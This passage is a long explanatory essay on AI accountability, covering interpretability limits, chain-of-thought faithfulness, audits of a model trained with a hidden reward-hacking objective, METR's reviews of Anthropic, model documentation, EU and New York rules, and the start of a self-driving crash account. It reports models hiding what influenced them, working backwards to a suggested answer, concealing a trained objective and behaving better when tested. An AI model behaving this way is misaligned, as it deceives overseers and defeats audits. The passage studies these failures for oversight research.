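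Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did. A trained researcher can often spot the key steps in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Since each graph explains the choice of one token, tracing every token of a 300-token answer at an hour and a half each would take 450 hours. An investigator wouldn't need to trace them all, but would have to know which ones mattered.

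A developer could use a graph to show that a faulty step had probably occurred, especially if experiments on the original model confirmed it. A graph with no sign of a fault would prove much less, and a company could not use one to clear itself. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method is very likely to miss computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

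People outside Anthropic can use the method on some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of a circuit-tracing library on models with up to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest open-weight models have a trillion or more.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

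Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anyone can read it in a few minutes without tracing the model's internal computations. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. If developers could rely on it being faithful, they would have the reasons for every output.

Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful examples of Haiku's written working. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, which matched its written working. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot work out directly. Its written working mentioned a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

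The researchers then told the model that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the cosine would have to be 0.8. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's written working changed to match it. The problems were somewhat artificial, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find.

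A simpler test compares a model's chain of thought with its behavior, without looking inside the model. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

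Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 300 questions from a broad set of academic subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

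The type of hint mattered as well. When the hint played on a model's tendency to agree with people, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who uses a model for a second opinion. If a doctor mentions her own diagnosis, the model may repeat it and argue for it without disclosing that she influenced the answer.

These percentages are rough because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that stores the answers and deletes the reasoning may therefore delete the only mention of what influenced the model.

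*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary test questions without planted hints, which few real users include. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

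A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful and still help someone watching for misconduct, who needs warning signs to appear often enough but does not need a complete account. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, even though some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. It also warns that the ability to monitor them may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions about a model would affect it. A court that wants the reasons for one decision needs more than a monitor does, because a method that usually works may have failed in that case.

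### Written reasoning in late 2026

The warning about fragility now looks justified. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning may leave little for a monitor to read, and one that can control its written reasoning could leave out signs of misbehavior.

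The researchers found that models can solve more problems without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. OpenAI relies on this monitoring when it argues that its models are safe, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

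Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that we should not give up the ability to scrutinise AI systems in order to make them more capable. Developers have some control over how easily a model can be monitored, because they choose its design and training text. A company that knowingly made its model's reasoning harder to read would have a weak excuse if it later could not explain what the model had done.

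### What a developer knows today

A developer sets its model's purpose and limits, although a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to list. It can measure the model's behaviour on any task or group of people that it thinks to test, and it publishes some of the results in documents called system cards. It can also keep a full record of an event by storing the prompt, the model version, the chain of thought and the answer. None of this requires a better theory of neural networks. A developer that lacks this understanding usually did not do the work or did not keep the files.

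The reasons for one output are harder to establish, but the developer can run the case again with one detail changed. If a bank's model refuses an applicant and then accepts her when only her postcode is different, the postcode mattered, whether or not the chain of thought mentioned it. The chain of thought can suggest which details to change. Rerunning the case works less well when the decision depended on a long conversation, because there are too many details to try one by one.

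Developers understand only parts of how their large language models work internally. Anthropic's researchers can explain a good deal about how Haiku adds two numbers, and Lindsey and colleagues traced the influence of a hidden objective in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have one. These successes suggest that not all of the opacity is fundamental. But if a court asked a developer today how its model came to write a particular paragraph, the developer would usually have to say that it did not know.

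## An experiment on how much access an auditor needs

A developer can search its own model for dangerous tendencies, but outsiders may not want to take its word for the result. An outside auditor can check, though what it finds depends partly on what the developer lets it see. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how much this access matters. The researchers, many of them at Anthropic, built a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to find it.

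### The hidden objective

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If the reward model has a fault, the language model may learn to exploit that fault instead of giving better answers.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 faults of this kind. For example, reward models supposedly gave high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. The researchers generated documents that presented the faults as real research findings, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then trained the model to exploit some of the faults. It also began to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers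 also trained it not to disclose this aim when asked.

A model that adds chocolate to a recipe to score well does little harm. The same aim would be more worrying in a model that gives medical advice, because the highest-scoring answer may not be the one the patient needs.

The four teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. A team in that position might notice the chocolate, but it would have to guess what the chocolate had in common with the model's other odd habits, and asking the model would not help. Still, only one team worked with such limited access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

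### Whether the auditors needed interpretability

The successful teams used several methods between them. One was a *sparse autoencoder*, an interpretability method that breaks a network's activity into features much like those in circuit tracing. If the same feature is active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe and when it reads about faulty reward models, the auditor can investigate whether the two may be connected. Teams also tried prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and they searched the training data, which contained the invented research findings.

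All three teams had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which of the two an auditor needs. The data probably made the search easier than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers had taught the model its objective with documents that spelled out the faults. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

In a follow-up study, researchers tried eight techniques on the model. One of them, having the model write the user's side of a conversation, did not involve looking inside it. The model had been trained to conceal its faults only when writing its own side, and it revealed information about them when writing the user's. So interpretability was not strictly necessary in this case. But commercial chat services do not usually let customers use this technique, and the researchers already knew the answer,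 which makes a clue easier to recognise.

Anthropic later built an AI agent to carry out such investigations and tried it on the same model. According to the company's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent found the cause of the odd behaviour in 13% of its investigations, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigations. At a 13% success rate, one search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model is safe. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that a model has a hidden objective should still be about 47% confident after such a search, assuming the agent never raises false alarms.

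### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. The last column of this table summarises what an auditor could conclude from each:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | That a fault exists, if some input triggers it |
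| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | The same, with a better-guided search |
| White-box | The weights, the internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Faults and dormant abilities that queries would probably miss, and some evidence that a fault is absent |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from, what the developer knew and how it responded |

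The main weakness of black-box access is that it cannot show a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind real users send, and gets no dangerous answers. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the public sends a million requests a day, the model could still give nearly 300 dangerous answers a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way after the audit as during it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

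*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits because they provide concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, work on any type of model, and carry fewer risks than audits with deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and doesn't settle when auditors need more.

In the triage example, an auditor with black-box access could change a patient's heart rate and see how the score changes, but could not discover from queries alone that the model does badly on patients taking beta-blockers. To discover that, the auditor would need hospital records showing which patients were on the drugs and which turned out to need urgent care.

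White-box access makes it much easier to search for failures. With the weights, an auditor can calculate the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. A program can then follow the gradient towards an input that makes the model fail, instead of guessing. For language models, these inputs are often apparent gibberish that nobody would think to type. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see what it is still able to do. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

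They also think that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only find examples of this or fail to find them. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program can't do better than chance, the chatbot is less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This seems right, but the program might be too crude to find the information.

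Outside-the-box access may matter most for accountability. An auditor who reads the triage company's test reports and emails can find out whether anyone saw the 25% figure before the man collapsed, which studying the weights would not reveal. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) similarly propose in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outside assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and examine data and test results. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They note that audits rarely lead to accountability in practice, partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and overlook the organisation around it.

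### Why developers limit access

Developers limit access mainly because someone who obtained a model's weights could use it without their safeguards, and because competitors could copy their methods. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

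These are good reasons not to publish the weights, but weaker reasons to keep an auditor out. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could send their analyses to the developer's computers and receive only the results. But results can reveal weights. In the circuit-tracing example, a feature with an activity of 3 added 1.2 to another feature. An auditor who saw both numbers could divide 1.2 by 3 to recover the weight, 0.4. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling objections to particular requests, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make this kind of remote access both flexible and secure.

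Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. Contracts could bind them to secrecy, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets, since rivals regularly try to hire them. But a developer may be less able to enforce its rules on visiting auditors than on its staff.

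### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to internal models and their reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had much less information when it reviewed Anthropic's account of its own models that autumn.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic reasons that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all their behaviour would probably have been noticed. It also expects its safeguards to stop most of the harm from narrower kinds of misalignment.

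Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case for safety will weaken as the models improve.

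One reason for doubt is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In March 2026, METR made this its main criticism of another Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation.

The public version of the August report left out some examples that the reviewers had read. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read the whole public report could therefore have come away with too favourable a view of that monitoring.

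The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but not whether the underlying tests were sound. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. Its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

METR had more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and talked to researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and was not given the chance. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true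 figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The public can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and share its broadest conclusions. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

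Brinsa also describes what METR's access added. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

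### Who chooses the auditor

Anthropic chose METR to review its work and could refuse individual requests for information during the study of its research. The company says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has some reason to be lenient.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced better terms. The journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models, but METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way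 regulators station examiners inside large banks.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison when the company first proposed the idea in September. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

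METR's reviews give some reason to doubt that these ties have silenced it. It made the criticisms in October, and in May 2026 it concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. But nobody outside can tell whether a more distant auditor would have been harsher. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR, unlike a bank examiner, does not work for a regulator that can punish the company it examines. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot fine the company or order it to withdraw a model, and nobody in the arrangement has a duty to act on what METR publishes. On Bovens's definition, METR is a useful source of information, but there may be no forum to use it.

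An auditor paid by the client can still be useful. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but in the United States the law restricts conflicts of interest, and a public board sets standards that registered auditors must follow. Kim and colleagues note that training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage. They also describe a trade-off between using a company's own auditors, who may have a conflict of interest, and using outsiders, who may not get the data they need.

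### New York City's law on hiring tools

A law can at least stop companies from deciding for themselves whether to hold an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. The city can fine employers that don't comply.

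The audit requires little understanding of the tool. The auditor mainly compares how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 0.75 times the men's. An auditor can calculate this from a spreadsheet of past applicants without seeing the model. The ratio could reveal a large disparity, but not its cause or whether the tool had treated a particular applicant fairly. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests like this and still have biases in its underlying reasoning.

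In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The clearest evidence came from 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and the comptroller's team had both reviewed. The department found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's team found 17 potential ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not have been violations, but even if only half were, the department had missed most of them.

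The department struggled to identify employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had little reason to complain. These problems had little to do with the models being opaque. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, under which it would do more to look for violations itself.

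## What model documentation passes from developers to others

Few people who depend on an AI system will have an auditor's access to it. For example, a hospital that buys a triage model, the regulator that supervises the hospital and the patients being triaged mostly have to rely on the developer's documentation.

### From model cards to system cards

In the 2010s, developers had no standard way to describe what they had built. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) contrasted this with the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper proposed that every dataset come with a similar account of why and how people collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for.

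*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, made a similar proposal for trained models. A model card was meant to be short, only a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). It has nine sections, which the triage company might fill in like this:

| Section | Entry for the triage model |
|---|---|
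| Model details | Version 3.2, its release date and whom to contact |
| Intended use | Advising nurses about adult emergency patients |
| Factors | Age, sex, pregnancy, regular medicines |
| Metrics | Share of urgent patients missed; share of alarms that are right |
| Evaluation data | Records of 10,000 past patients |
| Training data | Which hospitals and years the records came from |
| Quantitative analyses | Misses 8% of urgent patients overall, and 25% of those on beta-blockers |
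| Ethical considerations | A missed patient may wait for hours |
| Caveats and recommendations | Never tested on pregnant women |

The "factors" section probably takes the most thought. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. But the developer chooses the groups, so if the triage company had listed only age and sex, it could have filled in every section without discovering the 25% figure.

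The system cards that developers now publish for large language models are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports tests that a smile detector would not need, including tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research, and of how it behaves as an agent. In the agent tests, which Anthropic ran without its usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company building a product on the model could respond by adding its own filter.

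The card also reports outside testing, which readers could easily overinterpret. According to the card's summary, external tests were consistent with Anthropic's finding that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers. METR (2026), which tested the model on five tasks with ten business days of access, says it did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. METR drafted its own summary for the card, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

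System cards can be long and still omit information that the original model card was meant to include. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Yet *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. System cards usually include some information about training data. In Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the section on training data and process is about a page long.

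Anthropic corrected the June card two days after publishing it, partly because some charts had the wrong model's name on them, and listed the changes at the front. This helps accountability because someone investigating an incident may need to know what a customer could have read on a particular day.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, is the most systematic attempt to measure what developers disclose. A *foundation model* is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. The Index scores each company and its main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure.

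*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions on what goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on how people use it and with what effects. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

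| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers prepared the other six |

In 2025, the companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for disclosing how much people use their models and for what, 26% for computing power, and 29% for the models' impact. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Without this information, a customer cannot tell whether a model solved the test problems or had been trained on the answers.

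Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that good test results attract customers, while a list of risks might help people sue. If so, companies have a reason not to publish the information that would help a court decide what they knew.

Companies give other reasons for withholding information. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued that publishing the amount of computing power behind a model, together with its size and architecture, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers look for weaknesses. IBM nevertheless earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model, and 95 points overall. It may have had less to protect, since it said one of its Granite models cost about $10 million,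 far less than the most advanced models.

### Whether companies have become more secretive

The Index changed its methods in both 2024 and 2025, which may partly explain why average scores rose and then fell. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the original questions but asked companies to write reports, and many used these to publish new information. In 2025, the researchers wrote 55 new questions, altered 36 and left only nine unchanged. They also made the standard stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation".

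The set of companies changed too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The reports the researchers had to prepare themselves scored about half as high as the companies' own, partly because outsiders could not find unpublished information.

Seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions scored lower in 2025, though the stricter questions may explain some of that. Individual answers are better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much data it had trained on and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither company gave that information in 2025. Meta had described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar description for Llama 4. So at least some companies became more secretive, although the fall from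 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the change.

More recent studies show that scores depend heavily on the questions and the models. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that EU law requires. The average was 64.1%, and the top ten were all open-weight models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) used 24 of the Index's criteria about the first stage of training and found an average of 8.9 points across 41 entries. Models with open weights but no reproducible training process averaged only 5.19, so a customer who can download a model may still know little about how it was trained.

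### What EU law requires developers to write down

The EU's AI Act, which dates from 2024, makes some of this documentation compulsory. It requires different documents for different readers.

A company that sells a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients, must write a technical file before selling it, keep the file for ten years, and let the authorities inspect it. Article 11 and an annex require the file to cover the system's purpose, version, main design choices and training data. The Act borrows the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data. The file must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For the triage company, a signed report containing the 25% figure would be good evidence of who knew about the problem, and when.

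Under Article 13, deployers of a high-risk system get instructions, and the system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, how people should oversee it and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The hospital could argue that patients on beta-blockers are such a group, and the company could dispute whether it was "appropriate" to list them separately.

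Article 13 does not require an explanation of every output. The nurse could learn from the instructions that a score of 0.21 means a 21% chance of needing urgent care, but not that the man's heart rate had kept his score down.

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, its name for foundation models. Their developers must keep one set of documents for the authorities and give another to companies that build products on the model. A voluntary code of practice combines the two in a model documentation form, which marks who may receive each item. Companies building on the model get information such as its size, accepted uses and licence, while only the authorities get the amounts of computing power and energy used in training. Developers of many free, openly licensed models don't have to provide either set of documents.

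The public gets much less. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but Wan and colleagues note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, would still gain its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, the timetable is:

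| Documentation | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Already applies; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
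| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without receiving the instructions that Article 13 describes.

### Reconstructing one rejected application

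Documentation describes a system in general, but a person who has lost a job or a loan wants to know about one decision. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis published in November 2026 by the privacy and AI governance association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The decision may depend on several companies' models, data and software, and each company may hold only part of the record.

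In an invented example, a developer sells access to a language model, a software vendor builds a hiring tool on it, and an employer buys the tool. For each applicant, the tool sends the model a CV, the job advertisement and a prompt with instructions to give a score from 0 to 100 and deduct points for gaps in employment. The employer has set the threshold for an interview at 60. An applicant who spent two years caring for her father scores 57 and is rejected.

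She complains in February. The vendor runs her CV through the tool again and it scores 64, which would have been enough for an interview. But the developer replaced the model in December and kept the same name. On the November version, her CV scores between 55 and 59 in 20 runs (a language model can give different answers to the same prompt). When the vendor deletes the instruction about gaps, the CV scores between 68 and 72, so the instruction almost certainly kept her from getting an interview.

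To find this out, someone had to bring together four things:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer, and the vendor if its software recorded it | The new model's score of 64 suggests that she should have passed |
| Prompt | The vendor | Nobody learns about the deduction for gaps |
| Threshold | The employer, which set it, and the vendor, whose software applies it | Nobody can show that 57 was too low on that day |
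| Log of her CV, score and the time | The vendor, perhaps with a copy at the employer | Nobody can check that a rerun matches the original decision |

According to Jankov and Piernot, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt or thresholds. The employer in the example might therefore have only the log and its current threshold, so it could tell the applicant that she scored 57 but not why.

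The vendor may also struggle to establish the model's version. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine model providers on how well they disclose changes after release. They averaged 44.4%, ranging from 8 out of 37 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. If the vendor gets the model through a separate hosting company, that company may also have changed it, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save money. The paper found that hosts often disclosed such changes incompletely. Even a vendor that recorded the version cannot rerun the case if the developer has withdrawn that version.

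The AI Act will help once its rules on hiring tools apply. The vendor, as the provider of a high-risk system, will have to design the tool to log events automatically, and the employer will have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. But the Act does not specify which events hiring tools must record. The Act also requires a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers about the information and technical access the vendor needs, and the Digital Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. A careful vendor would use the agreement to get the model's exact version number with every score and advance notice when the developer plans to withdraw a version.

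The applicant could also take her complaint to a public body that enforces equality law. Under the Digital Omnibus, such a body can ask the authority that supervises AI products for documents, and that authority must request them from the vendor or the employer if necessary. This could spare her from working out which company holds which documents.

### Whether documents show understanding

A critic could object that this documentation shows only that a company has followed the rules. A company can become very good at filling in forms about a network it cannot explain. IBM's score of 95 does not mean that it understands its model better than Anthropic understands Claude. Wan and colleagues provided sample answers with their questions and found that almost all of IBM's disclosures copied the format of those samples.

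The objection is right about internal mechanism, because no document can contain an explanation the developer does not have. But the applicant's case depended on a sentence in a prompt, which anyone can read. A written statement also makes it harder for a company to change its story later. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can fine companies it supervises for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

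A more serious problem is that an accurate file can still omit the important test because nobody thought to run it. The remedy is for somebody to read the file and ask what is missing. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests this will not happen just because the documents exist.

The person affected may not get much from the documents either. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. The rejected applicant needs to know that the tool deducted points for the two years she spent caring for her father. She won't learn that from 319 pages about the model's hacking skills or a summary of its training data. EU law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions like this, but the employer can hardly give her one if the vendor has never shown the employer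 the prompt.

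## People who oversee AI systems: a fatal test drive and laboratory experiments

An operator who has read good documentation still has to notice when the system is going wrong and act in time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The person employed to supervise the car had been looking down until about a second before impact.

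The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, which was still in development. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents. The agency's investigators had the car's sensor data, video of the road and of Vasquez, and records from her phone.

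### What the software did

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The last six seconds went like this:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches the label between "other" and "vehicle" several times | Still looking down |
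| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
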